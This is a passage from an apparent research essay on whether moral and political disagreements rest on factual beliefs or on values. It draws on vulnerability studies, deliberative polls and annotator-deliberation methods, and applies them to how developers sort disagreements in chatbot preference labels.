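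Liberals and conservatives differed in whom they considered vulnerable. Womick and colleagues grouped 12 targets into four themes and asked several samples to rate how vulnerable the targets were. The table shows how conservatism correlated with these ratings in the online sample and in a sample of 1,832 religious Americans. The last column shows the share of variation in people's moral judgments that the ratings explained in the online sample, beyond what conservatism and moral foundations explained.

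| Theme | Targets | Online sample | Religious sample | Extra variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | Rainforests, coral reefs, the Earth | −0.36 | −0.25 | 10% |
| "The othered" | Undocumented immigrants, Muslims, transgender people | −0.47 | −0.41 | 5% |
| The powerful | Authorities, state troopers, corporate leaders | 0.29 | 0.15 | 2% |
| The divine | God, Jesus, the Bible | 0.26 | 0.08 | 4% |

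Liberals and conservatives clearly differ in how vulnerable they consider immigrants and other minorities, but they barely differ about the divine when everyone in the sample is religious. The differences are also of degree. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, quotes Womick as saying that people at both political extremes considered immigrants and transgender people more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives. The perceived gap was enormous among strong liberals and small among strong conservatives.

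Another study, by Womick and colleagues, comes closest to measuring how much moral disagreement rests on different factual beliefs. It asked 400 Americans to judge six scenarios, three of which usually trouble liberals more (such as a florist refusing to work with a gay couple) and three of which usually trouble conservatives more (such as students burning the American flag). Conservatism predicted judgments of the first three with a β of −0.47 and of the other three with a β of 0.39. These figures fell to −0.29 and 0.26 after accounting for participants' views of how vulnerable the gay couple, the flag and so on were. So between a third and two-fifths of the political difference went along with differences in perceived vulnerability.

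That share could underestimate how much disagreement rests on beliefs, because the study measured only one kind of belief. People might also disagree about whether detention deters illegal immigration or how much environmental protections cost. The share could also be an overestimate, if people call a target vulnerable because they already think attacking it is wrong.

Dolan reports a study of 484 people's positions on eight contested issues, such as transgender rights and health insurance regulation. Vulnerability ratings explained some variation that moral foundations did not, and they predicted positions much better than moral foundations did on issues involving the environment and marginalized groups. This counts against the idea that people disagree about politics only because they have different concerns, but it doesn't show that their concerns are the same.

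### Are assumptions of vulnerability factual beliefs?

Womick and colleagues argue that their account avoids the circularity of moral foundations theory because a belief about vulnerability, such as that children are easy to hurt, isn't itself moral. But two of their three scales ask about "mistreatment" and "victimization", words that, like "harmful" and "dangerous", evaluate as well as describe. Two people could agree about how often teenagers swear at state troopers and how the troopers feel about it, yet give troopers different vulnerability scores because only one thinks troopers are owed respect.

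The ratings of sacred objects show the problem most clearly. In a study of 396 people, the American flag and the Bible averaged 2.38 for vulnerability, compared with 1.36 for a frying pan and a block of concrete, and 4.60 for babies and young children. Conservatives rated the sacred objects as more vulnerable than liberals did (a correlation of 0.41). Womick and colleagues suggest that these ratings aren't merely symbolic, because people see the objects as somewhat alive. But the objects' average rating for being alive or having a mind was 1.40, where 1 means not at all. Seeing them as alive accounted for only about a quarter of the statistical link between conservatism and the vulnerability ratings. Much of the rest may come from people who know that a Bible can't feel anything but think that nobody should deface it.

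The ratings may also depend on whom people have in mind. Two people who accept the same statistics about undocumented immigrants could give very different ratings if one thinks first of children in detention and the other of members of drug cartels. Womick and colleagues report that political commentary on each side emphasizes different members of the group in roughly this way. In another study that Dolan describes, 403 people rated only abstract definitions of the four themes, and the same political differences appeared. This makes it less likely that people were reacting to particular charged words, but an abstract definition leaves them even freer to imagine their own examples.

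Some of the assumptions are genuine beliefs that no evidence could readily settle. Womick and colleagues point out that people have to guess at another being's suffering because they can't observe it directly. A marine biologist can measure how fast a coral reef is dying, but nobody can similarly measure whether sin hurts God. Whether a four-week-old fetus can be a victim is a question partly about its nervous system and partly about what makes something a victim. If we count all of these as factual disagreements, we should expect better information to resolve only some of them.

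### Two attempts to change the belief

The results so far are all correlations. In a further experiment, Womick and colleagues tried to change how vulnerable the characters in a story seemed. They asked 506 Americans to read about Nicole French, the chief executive of an investment bank, who walks to her car after working late. It is almost dark, and a homeless man called James Smith asks her for money at the entrance to the garage. She has plenty of money, but she hurries past.

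About a third of the participants, chosen at random, then wrote a few sentences about ways the executive could be vulnerable. Another group did the same for the homeless man, and a control group wrote nothing.

| | Control | Executive's vulnerability | Homeless man's vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| How vulnerable chief executives are (1–5) | 2.40 | 2.71 | 2.23 |
| How wrong her behavior was (1–7) | 4.34 | 3.85 | 4.38 |

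Writing about the executive's vulnerability raised participants' ratings of how vulnerable executives are by 0.31 points and lowered their ratings of how wrong the executive's behavior was by 0.49 points. Both changes are modest, but they are what Turiel's account predicts. Writing about the homeless man had no detectable effect on ratings of wrongness. Dolan reports that it made the executive's behavior seem significantly more wrong, but the averages in Womick and colleagues' preprint are almost identical to the control group's. Writing about him also didn't detectably raise ratings of how vulnerable homeless people are, perhaps because participants already thought them very vulnerable. That half of the experiment therefore can't show whether changing this belief would change the moral judgment.

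The half that worked can be interpreted in more than one way. Participants who thought about the executive's vulnerability may have realized that a woman alone in a dark garage has a good reason to hurry, which would mean their beliefs about her situation changed. Or they may have felt more sympathy for her and so given her interests more weight. The experiment that showed people videos of a self-driving car crashing was ambiguous in the same way. Womick and colleagues also didn't test whether the difference between liberals and conservatives would shrink if both had the same beliefs about vulnerability.

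*Intuitions or Informational Assumptions?* (Rampy, 2015), a University of Vermont dissertation, tested the two accounts against each other and came to the opposite conclusion. Rampy reasoned that changing what people assume about their own group and other groups should change their moral judgments if assumptions shape those judgments, but not if the assumptions are only justifications that people invent afterward. In the first study, liberals and conservatives answered questions about which considerations are morally relevant while imagining that they were in the United States, Iran or no particular country. In the second, they read about the government of the United States, Iran or a fictional country called Kasbara violating the rights of a minority group.

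Neither liberals' nor conservatives' judgments differed significantly between the countries in either study. Rampy sees this as support for the view that moral judgments come from intuitions.

A null result like this is hard to interpret. Someone who imagines being in Iran might change many beliefs, but it isn't obvious that any of them would affect whether they consider loyalty or fairness morally relevant. Most people who think that governments shouldn't violate minorities' rights think so about every government, and would give the same answer in all three versions whichever account is right. A better test would change a particular belief that the verdict is supposed to depend on, such as whether the minority group was planning an attack, and confirm that participants' belief had changed.

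### Disagreement among economists

Experts argue mostly about evidence, so they might be less likely to disagree about values. Victor Fuchs, Alan Krueger and James Poterba tested this in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (1998), surveying 65 labor economists and 69 specialists in public economics at 40 leading American research universities. Each economist gave opinions on policy proposals and estimated relevant quantities, such as how strongly employment responds to the minimum wage, with 95% confidence intervals. They also answered questions about values, such as income redistribution and the trade-off between efficiency and equity.

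Fuchs and his co-authors found that the economists' policy positions were more closely related to their values than to their estimates, even though the estimates varied widely. The estimates varied by more than the economists' own confidence intervals would suggest, so many of the economists were overconfident.

However, the comparison probably overstates the role of values. Support for income redistribution in general is already close to a policy position, much as answers to questions about purity are close to judgments about sex. An estimate of one quantity is a much smaller part of the case for a policy. An economist may oppose a higher minimum wage because of beliefs about its effects on prices, training or small firms, which a question about employment would miss.

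A survey by Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje, *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), comes closer to a real decomposition, because economists already have a formula for the decision. The social discount rate is the yearly rate at which governments reduce the value of future costs and benefits when they compare them with present ones. At 2%, preventing $1 million of damage in 100 years is worth about $138,000 today. At 3.5%, it is worth only about $32,000. The simple Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, calculates the rate as

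social discount rate = δ + η × g

Here g is the expected growth rate of consumption per person, which is a forecast, and δ is the rate at which we should discount people's welfare just because it comes later, which is a value judgment. The parameter η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists often treat η as a value judgment too, because it expresses how much we mind inequality between generations, though some try to estimate it from behavior.

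With δ at 0, η at 1 and growth of 2%, the discount rate is 2%. An economist who raises δ to 1.5% gets 3.5%, and so does one who leaves δ at 0 but forecasts growth of 3.5%. The two would recommend the same policies, but only the second would change their recommendations after learning that growth will be 2%.

Drupp and his co-authors asked more than 200 experts for each part of the formula. The average growth forecast was 1.7% (with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points), the average δ was 1.1% (about 1.5 points), and the average η was 1.35 (about 0.85). Starting from these averages, raising δ by one standard deviation raises the discount rate by about 1.5 points, compared with about 1.4 points for η and 1.2 points for growth. So if experts followed the formula, the factual forecast would matter a lot, though somewhat less than either of the other two parts.

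Most of the experts didn't follow the formula for the discount rate. Putting their average answers into it gives 3.4%, but their average recommendation was about 2.3%. Some economists think, for instance, that governments should base the discount rate on market interest rates, which is a disagreement about how to choose a rate. The experts agreed more on the final number than on how to reach it. The median recommendation was 2%, and more than three-quarters of the experts said they would find that rate acceptable.

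### Beliefs that follow from values

These decompositions all treat beliefs as one input to a judgment and values as another. But people may also hold beliefs because they suit their values. Suppose researchers survey 100 supporters and 100 opponents of the death penalty, and 80 of the supporters think it deters murder, compared with 20 of the opponents. This looks like a disagreement about facts. If the supporters favor the death penalty because they think it saves lives, many would change their minds on learning that it doesn't. If they favor it because they think murderers deserve to die, and believe in deterrence because it strengthens their case, they would still support it. The survey results would be the same in both cases, and also if people had taken both the belief and the verdict from their party or church.

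In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper tested how people with strong views on the death penalty treat evidence. They gave 48 undergraduates, half supporters and half opponents, two invented studies, one that seemed to show that the death penalty deterred murder and one that seemed to show that it didn't. The studies used different methods, and the researchers varied which method went with which result. Students found the study that agreed with them more convincing, whichever method it used. After reading both studies, both groups said that their original views had become stronger. This polarization is less certain than the bias in how students rated the studies, because it was measured by asking them how their views had changed.

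Psychologists have usually assumed that people engage in motivated reasoning without noticing and would stop if they noticed. In one survey, 78% agreed with statements saying, in effect, that being able to justify their beliefs with arguments and evidence was important to them. But people seem to make exceptions for morality. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2020) reports three studies that asked participants what someone should believe when the evidence conflicts with a moral obligation, as when a friend is accused of a crime. Participants treated the obligation as a legitimate reason for belief. They demanded less evidence for a morally good belief than for a morally risky one, and sometimes thought that a belief's moral value alone justified holding it, even if the evidence was poor.

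In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) report that people apply the same standard to themselves. Their first two studies, with 122 and 225 American adults, covered beliefs such as whether God exists, whether people have free will and whether genetically modified food is safe. Participants were more likely to hold a belief, and to feel justified in holding it, if they considered it morally good, even after accounting for how much evidence they thought they had. In later studies, the researchers gave people a moral reason to resist a conclusion, such as that accepting it would be disrespectful or risky. People then became more skeptical, admitted that morality had influenced their reasoning, and approved of that influence. People usually think that others are more biased than they are, but these participants didn't see more moral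 bias in others than in themselves.

The difference between the two ways affects whether evidence can end a disagreement. Someone who demands more proof before accepting an unwelcome conclusion, such as a friend's guilt, can still accept it if the proof is good enough. Someone who thinks that loyalty alone justifies believing in the friend's innocence has no particular reason to change their mind when given more evidence. Both would say in a survey that the friend is innocent, and the survey would record a factual disagreement with anyone who thinks the friend is guilty.

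Two of Womick and colleagues' results suggest that participants weren't making up their vulnerability ratings on the spot. The ratings were very stable over a week, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.93. Explicit ratings also had correlations of 0.31 to 0.45 with an indirect measure, in which 278 people saw a word such as "rainforest" flash up and then guessed whether an unfamiliar Chinese character meant something vulnerable. Womick and colleagues conclude that the ratings are genuine perceptions and not justifications invented afterward. But a belief that someone adopted years ago because it suited their values would also be stable and come to mind quickly.

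### What a test would need

To find out whether a verdict depends on a belief, researchers have to change the belief and see if the verdict changes. Asking people for their reasons isn't enough, because they may sincerely give a reason they thought of only after reaching the verdict. Statistical controls don't solve the problem either, since a model that treats the belief as the cause of the verdict can fit the same survey data as well as one that treats it as the effect.

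The change in belief has to come from something researchers assign at random, because people who change their own minds about the facts may do so after changing their values. Researchers also have to check that the belief changed, as they would with annotators told to suppose a certain risk. Someone who reads a study finding that the death penalty doesn't deter murder may reject it. If they accept it and still support the death penalty, their support doesn't depend on deterrence, although it may depend on another belief, such as that executions cost less than life in prison. If they accept it and stop supporting the death penalty, the belief probably mattered, unless the study also made them care more about prisoners.

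Cusimano and Lombrozo's later studies run roughly the reverse experiment, giving people a moral stake in a conclusion and measuring what they then believe. Together with the experiment about the executive, they suggest that values and factual beliefs influence each other, so a disagreement can be partly factual even if values helped produce the belief.

The most informative study would give liberals and conservatives the same evidence and compare how far their factual beliefs and their moral judgments converge. Coral reefs might be a good subject. Liberals and conservatives differ over how vulnerable the environment is, and ratings of its vulnerability predicted moral judgments better than ratings for any other theme. Biologists can also supply evidence that both sides might accept. If the two groups came to agree about how fast reefs are dying and what would save them, but still disagreed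 as much as before about whether damaging one is wrong, their disagreement would probably be about how much reefs matter.

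## What does deliberation settle, and what does it leave?

Since 1994, political scientists have run deliberative polls, in which a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, spends a few days learning about the subject from the same evidence and discussing it, and then answers the questionnaire again. This method suggests a simple way to sort disagreements among annotators. A disagreement that disappears once people have heard the same facts and arguments would count as factual or instrumental, and one that survives would count as terminal.

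With this sorting rule, developers wouldn't have to ask annotators hypothetical questions. But the rule only works if discussion corrects people's beliefs without changing their values.

### A weekend in Manchester

The first deliberative poll was about crime in Britain. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002), in *Considered Opinions*, describe how it worked:

1. Interviewers questioned a random sample of 869 voters about crime policy, relevant facts and their values.
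2. They invited everyone to a weekend in Manchester, with expenses paid and £50 on top, and 301 people came. These people resembled the rest of the sample on most questions, though they knew slightly more about law and politics.
3. Before the weekend, participants received a booklet with the main proposals and the arguments for and against each.
4. In Manchester, they spent about five and a half hours in 20 randomly assigned small groups, each with a trained moderator.
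5. They also questioned a panel of experts for three hours and politicians from the three main parties for two.
6. At the end, they filled in the policy questionnaire again.

The small groups discussed each policy's probable effects and how to weigh them. So participants heard arguments about values along with the facts, which makes the sorting rule harder to apply.

The share of participants who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%, and the share who knew that it had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20% to 58%. Average answers changed significantly on 35 of 52 questions about policies and their factual premises. On a five-point scale, support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19, while support for the right to remain silent under police questioning rose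 from 2.81 to 3.19. The average answer on whether death is the most appropriate sentence for some crimes hardly changed, from 3.80 to 3.79.

The averages don't show that people had disagreed about prison because of the facts and about the death penalty because of their values. Only 58% of participants gave the same answer about the death penalty both times, so many changed their minds, but their changes canceled out in the average. And if everyone becomes more lenient by the same amount, the average falls but people disagree as much as before.

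The sorting rule needs a measure of how far apart people are. Luskin and colleagues combined related questions into five scales from 0 to 1 and reported each scale's standard deviation, which measures that spread.

| Support for | Average before | Average after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter punishment | 0.597 | 0.537 | 0.157 | 0.180 |
| Tackling social causes of crime | 0.787 | 0.835 | 0.176 | 0.136 |
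| More police and police powers | 0.648 | 0.586 | 0.198 | 0.205 |
| Weaker protections for suspects | 0.445 | 0.406 | 0.169 | 0.173 |
| Self-protection by citizens | 0.696 | 0.662 | 0.162 | 0.171 |

Participants ended up further apart on four of the five scales, though only slightly on three of them. The scales may explain part of this, because people have more room to differ when the average is near the middle. Still, most of the disagreement remained after a weekend of shared information.

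Information can even create disagreement. If annotators 1 and 4 from the crash diet example both at first believe there is an 80% chance that the plan is dangerous, both vote for B. If they then learn that the chance is only 20%, annotator 1 switches to A, while annotator 4 stays with B. Their shared mistake had hidden the difference in their values. A developer who looked only for disagreements that survive discussion would miss this one, because the annotators agreed at the start.

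### Did learning the facts change people's minds?

Luskin and colleagues found that participants who knew the most at the end had generally moved furthest in the direction of the overall change. On four of the five scales, someone who got all seven factual questions right moved about 7% to 10% of the scale further than someone who got none right. They used knowledge at the end instead of the gain in knowledge because people who already knew most of the answers couldn't gain much.

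This is some evidence that learning mattered, but people who pick up facts probably also listen more closely to moral arguments. Experts who defended suspects' rights asked participants to imagine being accused of a crime they hadn't committed. That may have taught some people how easily the police can get the wrong person, or it may have made them care more about the innocent. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of new information from the effects of new ways of looking at the issue.

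They also asked the questions about values only once, before the weekend, because they expected little change. That was a reasonable way to save time, but the sorting rule depends on values staying the same, and the poll can't show whether they did.

The Manchester poll had no control group either, so some of the individual changes may come from non-attitudes. But random answers can't easily explain why the average moved toward leniency on so many questions.

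In September 2019, Stanford University's *America in One Room* brought together 523 registered voters to discuss five major national issues over a long weekend. The participants and a control group that did not attend answered the same questions before and after the event. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report large changes in participants' policy views that reduced polarization, along with large decreases in affective polarization, which is hostility toward the other party's supporters.

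The control group makes it much more likely that the weekend caused the changes. But the decrease in hostility creates another problem for the sorting rule. People who come to like their opponents may give more weight to their opponents' interests, or accept a policy they would have rejected from someone they disliked. Either could bring the two sides closer on policy without anyone learning a new fact.

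### Agreeing on what the choice is about

Deliberation can also help people agree on what they disagree about. Suppose a third of a group ranks three sources of electricity as coal, gas, wind, another third ranks them gas, wind, coal, and the rest rank them wind, coal, gas. Then most people prefer coal to gas, most prefer gas to wind, and most prefer wind to coal. Whichever source the group picks, most people would rather have one of the others.

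This can't happen if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be put in one order such that everyone has a favorite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. Coal, gas and wind have a natural order, from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean. Someone who cares mostly about cost might rank them coal, gas, wind, and someone who cares mostly about the environment might rank them wind, gas, coal. The people who ranked them wind, coal, gas don't fit this order, because they put gas last even though it lies between wind and coal.

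List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, measured how close people's preferences come to this pattern by finding the order that fits the most people and recording the share it fits. Across 13 issues from nine deliberative polls, this share rose by an average of 10 percentage points after deliberation. It rose by 14 points for seven issues that had received little public attention and essentially did not change for three prominent ones, such as whether Australia should become a republic. The largest increase, from 52% to 80%, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property tax revenue.

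People didn't generally come to agree on the best option. List and colleagues measured agreement as the probability that two people drawn at random have the same favorite, which they calculated by squaring the share of people who favored each option and adding up the results. This probability fell on nine of the 13 issues, including revenue sharing, where it went from 0.318 to 0.308.

The disagreement that remains after deliberation may not all be over ends. People who agree that the choice is between cheap and clean electricity might differ only in how much they care about each. But they could also agree that wind is cleaner and more expensive than gas while disagreeing about how much cleaner or more expensive it is, which is a disagreement over facts.

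It doesn't require much understanding either, since people can copy a ranking from politicians they trust. List and colleagues think copying isn't the whole explanation, because the share rose by 15 points among participants who knew the most afterward and by 5 points among the rest.

Three of the polls, which Texas electric utilities commissioned, also asked people to rank broader goals, and these rankings changed too. In one poll, the number who put using renewable resources first fell from 94 to 58, and the number who put environmental quality first rose from 29 to 73. People seem to have replaced a means with the end it serves, though the totals don't show whether the same people made that switch. In another poll, the number who put meeting everyone's basic electricity needs first fell from 93 to 60, and the number who put an adequate supply first rose from 34 to 76. People may have come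 to care less about those who can't afford electricity, or they may have decided that nobody's needs could be met without enough supply. So people's answers to a question about goals can also reflect their beliefs about means.

For a crash diet request, developers could ask annotators to rank more than two responses, for example a refusal, a bare outline of the diet and a full plan with medical precautions. Most people would probably rank these by how much help they want the model to give. An annotator who puts the full plan first, the refusal second and the outline last doesn't fit this pattern, but may have a good reason, such as believing that people who get only an outline hurt themselves most often. It would be worth asking annotators to explain unusual rankings before treating them as noise.

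### Values, beliefs and options

*Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) distinguishes agreement on values, on what a policy will do, and on which policy to choose. It illustrates this with a dispute over the Bloomfield Track, a road through a rainforest in northern Australia.

| Group | Puts most weight on | Believes the road | Wants to |
|---|---|---|---|
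| Pragmatists | The local community | Helps the community | Keep it |
| Preservationists | The environment | Harms the environment | Close it |
| Optimists | The environment, but also the community | Helps the environment | Keep it |

The optimists thought that tourists who saw the rainforest would want to protect it. Their disagreement with the preservationists was therefore mainly about means, and good evidence about tourism might settle it. The same evidence might not change the pragmatists' minds, because they had different priorities.

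Twelve people discussed the road in a citizens' jury, a small panel of the public that hears evidence and considers what to do. At the start, no more than four jurors shared the same first choice among five options. By the end, seven wanted to close the road. They had become more skeptical that it gave the community better access, and more convinced that leaving it open in any form would bring further development to the rainforest.

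The shift toward closure doesn't by itself show that the evidence persuaded the jurors, though it looks that way. Luskin and colleagues note that small groups often move toward an extreme as their members talk to each other, so the discussion itself could have caused the shift.

Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a weaker form of each kind of agreement, which they call meta-consensus. People can accept that an opponent's values are legitimate without sharing them, or that a belief is credible without holding it. They can also agree on which options are worth considering, or on a single order of options, as with electricity. Meta-consensus often matters more in practice than full agreement because it is easier to reach and can still be enough for a decision.

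A series of meetings in Colorado about HIV policy brought together 60 to 70 participants, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights. Neither side changed the other's values. But they agreed that prevention should suit communities whose members have a range of moral views, and they jointly recommended measures including moral education in schools and sexually explicit material aimed at gay men. Each side still objected to one of these measures. Someone who saw only the recommendations would conclude that the two sides had resolved their disagreement, but they had only agreed on how to act despite it.

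Meta-consensus can also come from manipulation. When Australia debated becoming a republic, opponents called the proposal, under which parliament would appoint the president, a "politician's republic". Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that this slogan is why many people already saw the choice in the same terms before the deliberative poll. If a briefing describes responses as more or less "safe", annotators will probably agree that the choice is about safety, whether or not they would have thought so themselves.

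### Annotators who argue with each other

Researchers have tried similar methods with annotators, mostly on tasks simpler than judging a chatbot. *Cicero* pairs online workers who, answering alone, gave different answers to the same question, and lets them argue in a chat window. Workers can change their answers after the discussion, and either one can end it, including by reporting that they can't agree. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) tested the system on questions with right answers.

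In one task, workers decided whether a sentence supported a claim about a person, such as that they had lived in a particular place. Arguing in the chat improved individual workers' accuracy by 16.7 percentage points. An earlier system, which showed workers one prewritten counterargument, improved it by 6.8 points. In a word-association task with many possible answers, based on the game Codenames, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

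This is strong evidence that argument can settle disagreements when one side is wrong and the other can show why. But many of the mistakes may have been about the instructions. In early trials, Chen and colleagues noticed that workers were more persuasive when they cited a specific part of the guidelines, so the researchers gave each rule a short name. Correcting a misreading of a rule resolves underspecification or a slip, which isn't the same as learning a fact about the world.

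Preference pairs have no known correct answer to check against. If two annotators argue over two responses about a crash diet and both end up choosing response B, the developer can't tell whether the one who switched learned something or was just less confident in arguments. Deliberation would be easier to trust for particular claims in a response, such as how many calories the diet provides, because those can be checked.

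### Sending each item to the right remedy

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) ask whether it helps to treat each kind of uncertainty differently. Their workflow adds context when each annotator is unsure how to rate an item (ambiguity) and sends the item to discussion when annotators give different ratings (disagreement).

To measure the two separately, annotators mark a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single point. The ambiguity score is the average width of these ranges. The disagreement score depends on how much the ranges overlap, with an adjustment for the fact that wide ranges overlap more often by chance:

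disagreement = −average over annotators *i* of Σ [share of *i*'s range that overlaps *j*'s − width of *j*'s range]

The sum covers all the other annotators *j*, and widths are fractions of the whole scale. Here is how the scores work with two annotators who rate how toxic a comment is from 0 to 1:

| Situation | Ranges | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fairly sure, same rating | 0.2–0.4 and 0.2–0.4 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
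| Both fairly sure, different ratings | 0.2–0.4 and 0.6–0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both unsure | 0.1–0.7 and 0.3–0.9 | 0.6 | −0.07 |

The ranges distinguish the last two cases, which might look alike with ordinary ratings because unsure annotators can easily pick different points. But once two ranges don't overlap, the disagreement score depends only on their width, not on how far apart they are. Two annotators who are completely certain of opposite ratings would score about 0, lower than the pair in the second row, so the score isn't a good measure of how strongly people disagree.

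Chen and Zhang tested the workflow on 50 word pairs, which workers rated for similarity, and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which workers rated for toxicity. For context, they added a sentence using each word to the word pairs, and the comment being replied to for the Wikipedia comments. Separate groups of workers rated items, discussed why their ratings differed and proposed a guideline to prevent similar disagreements. The researchers added five of these guidelines to the toxicity instructions and six to the word-similarity instructions. New workers then rated all the items again, some with the added context and others with the added guidelines.

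| Result for the highest-scoring 10% of items | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in ambiguity after adding context | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Fall in disagreement after adding guidelines | 22.2% | 11.2% |

These reductions were statistically significant, but each was measured on only five items, the top 10% of 50. Some decrease was also likely without any intervention, because items that score extremely high once tend to score lower the next time. The other remedy's results are a rough check on this. Guidelines didn't significantly reduce ambiguity on the most ambiguous items, and context didn't significantly reduce disagreement on the most disputed ones, so this effect probably doesn't explain the whole decrease.

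Adding context to every item reduced ambiguity overall. Disagreement rose slightly, by 2.06% for word similarity and 3.54% for toxicity, but neither increase met the researchers' threshold for significance. Context could plausibly increase disagreement. People who can't tell whether a comment is a joke may accept a wide range of ratings, and those ranges will overlap. Once the context shows that it was a joke, they have to decide whether such jokes are toxic, and they may disagree about that. Chen and Zhang suggest that context may have brought out disagreements of this kind.

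Chen and Zhang also simulated the full workflow, using context for the 10% most ambiguous items, guidelines for the 10% most disputed of the rest, and the original ratings for everything else. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly. The simulation dealt with ambiguity first because, according to Chen and Zhang, Schaekermann and colleagues had found that deliberation can fail to resolve disagreements when the context is unclear or missing. That order seems sensible for preference pairs too, since annotators who picture users of different ages could argue about a crash diet without noticing that they are answering different questions.

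The study provides less evidence about whether discussion resolves disagreements over values. The workers who gave the final ratings hadn't taken part in any discussion, so it hadn't persuaded them. They were following new instructions, one of which was that statements about policies rather than people aren't toxic. A worker who thinks that some attacks on policies are toxic can follow that rule without agreeing with it. Less disagreement after a new guideline may therefore mean only that the developer has decided for everyone.

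### Where the sorting rule goes wrong

Suppose the four annotators from the crash diet example meet to discuss the responses, and annotator 1's beliefs are correct. Annotators 2, 3 and 4 all first vote for B, but only annotator 4 does so because of different values. The sorting rule classifies people who switch to A as having had different beliefs, and people who stay with B as having different values.

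| Annotator | What happens | Vote | Sorting rule infers a difference in | Real difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Accepts a dietitian's estimate of the danger | B to A | Belief | Belief |
| 2 | Distrusts the dietitian | Stays with B | Values | Belief |
| 3 | Hears no good evidence about users | Stays with B | Values | Belief |
| 4 | Goes along with the group | B to A | Belief | Values |
| 4 | Comes to put less weight on harm | B to A | Belief | Values |

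The rule is right only for the case in the first row. The Manchester poll gives some indication of how often the other cases occur.

Conformity was fairly weak in Luskin and colleagues' study. If people had simply gone along with their groups, opinions within each group should have become more alike. This happened in 53 of 100 cases (20 groups, each measured on five scales). It was much more common for the social causes of crime (85% of groups) than for punishment (25%). Luskin and colleagues also estimated that being in the group with the highest starting average instead of the lowest moved a participant by only about 4% of the scale, averaged over the five scales.

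Annotators might conform more than participants in deliberative polls. According to List and colleagues, moderators at these polls try not to steer people toward or away from agreement. In Chen and Zhang's study, however, workers couldn't leave a discussion until someone had proposed a guideline. Annotators may also worry that disagreeing with the majority will lose them future work, especially if the developer measures quality by agreement.

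Someone who honestly changes their values is harder to classify. If another annotator describes feeling humiliated when a doctor refused to discuss dieting, annotator 4 might reduce the weight on harm from 100 to 40, which is enough to switch their vote to A. This change is legitimate, and a developer may want to use the new vote. But the original disagreement was terminal, and it would be a mistake to tell others who share annotator 4's original values that better information would change their minds.

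But false beliefs often survive deliberation. After the weekend in Manchester, 42% of participants still didn't know that Britain had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined. The share who knew that British courts couldn't sentence a murderer to death fell from 85% to 80%, though the drop was probably due to chance. Participants weren't asked whether executions deter murder, so we can't tell from the poll whether beliefs about deterrence changed, or whether people who still disagreed about the death penalty agreed about its effects.

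Some people hear the evidence and reject it, especially if it supports a conclusion they find morally unwelcome. Organizers of deliberative polls try to prevent distrust by having an advisory committee with different points of view set the agenda and prepare the briefing materials (Fishkin, 2018). When a refusal is disputed, developers could similarly ask people on both sides to approve the briefing. This wouldn't help annotator 3, because even a trusted briefing can't provide evidence that doesn't exist. Many disagreements about how users will respond to a chatbot would persist for that reason, and the sorting rule would count all of them as terminal.

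### Controls that would help

The simplest control is to let people vote privately after the discussion. Deliberative polls already do this with a confidential survey, according to Real Democracy Now's *Deliberative polling with Professor Fishkin*. If annotator 4 says A in front of the group and B in private, the agreement wasn't sincere. A private vote wouldn't catch someone who has come to trust the majority's judgment more than their own.

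Developers could also give the same pair and the same briefing to several separate groups. If one group ends up unanimous for A and another unanimous for B, the briefing alone can't explain the agreement within each group. Conformity, persuasive speakers or facts that came up in only one group must have contributed.

To separate the effects of information from those of discussion, researchers could randomly assign annotators to four groups. One group would only vote twice, which shows how much opinions change on their own. Another would read the briefing without talking to anyone, a third would talk without the briefing, and the last would do both. If most of the change appears among people who only read the briefing, it probably comes from information. The discussion-only group is harder to interpret because people also tell each other facts.

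In the New Haven poll, half the participants discussed the local airport first and revenue sharing second, and the other half did the reverse. List and colleagues report that most or all of the increase in single-peakedness on revenue sharing came in the period when each half discussed that topic, so reading the briefing materials at home had apparently done little to increase it. But that period included both small-group discussions and sessions with experts, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered.

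A delayed retest would show whether changes last once people have left the group. According to PolicyEd, an educational site from the Hoover Institution at Stanford, the participants in America in One Room went back to their old views. They may have forgotten what they learned, gone home to friends who disagreed with it, or stopped feeling pressure to accommodate the other side. Repeating the factual questions along with the policy questions would help distinguish these explanations. If people still remember the facts but have returned to their old policy views, something other than the facts probably changed their minds.

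None of these controls detects a sincere change in values, so researchers also need to measure beliefs and values before and after the discussion. The conditional questions described earlier could do this. Before the discussion, annotator 4 chooses B even under annotator 1's assumptions about the danger and the users. If annotator 4 chooses A in private under the same assumptions afterward, annotator 4 probably gives less weight to harm than before. Suppose instead that annotator 2 chooses A under those assumptions both times. If annotator 2 also reports a lower estimate of the danger after the discussion and switches to A on the ordinary question, the discussion has most likely corrected a belief.

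## Why might facts and values need different aggregation rules?

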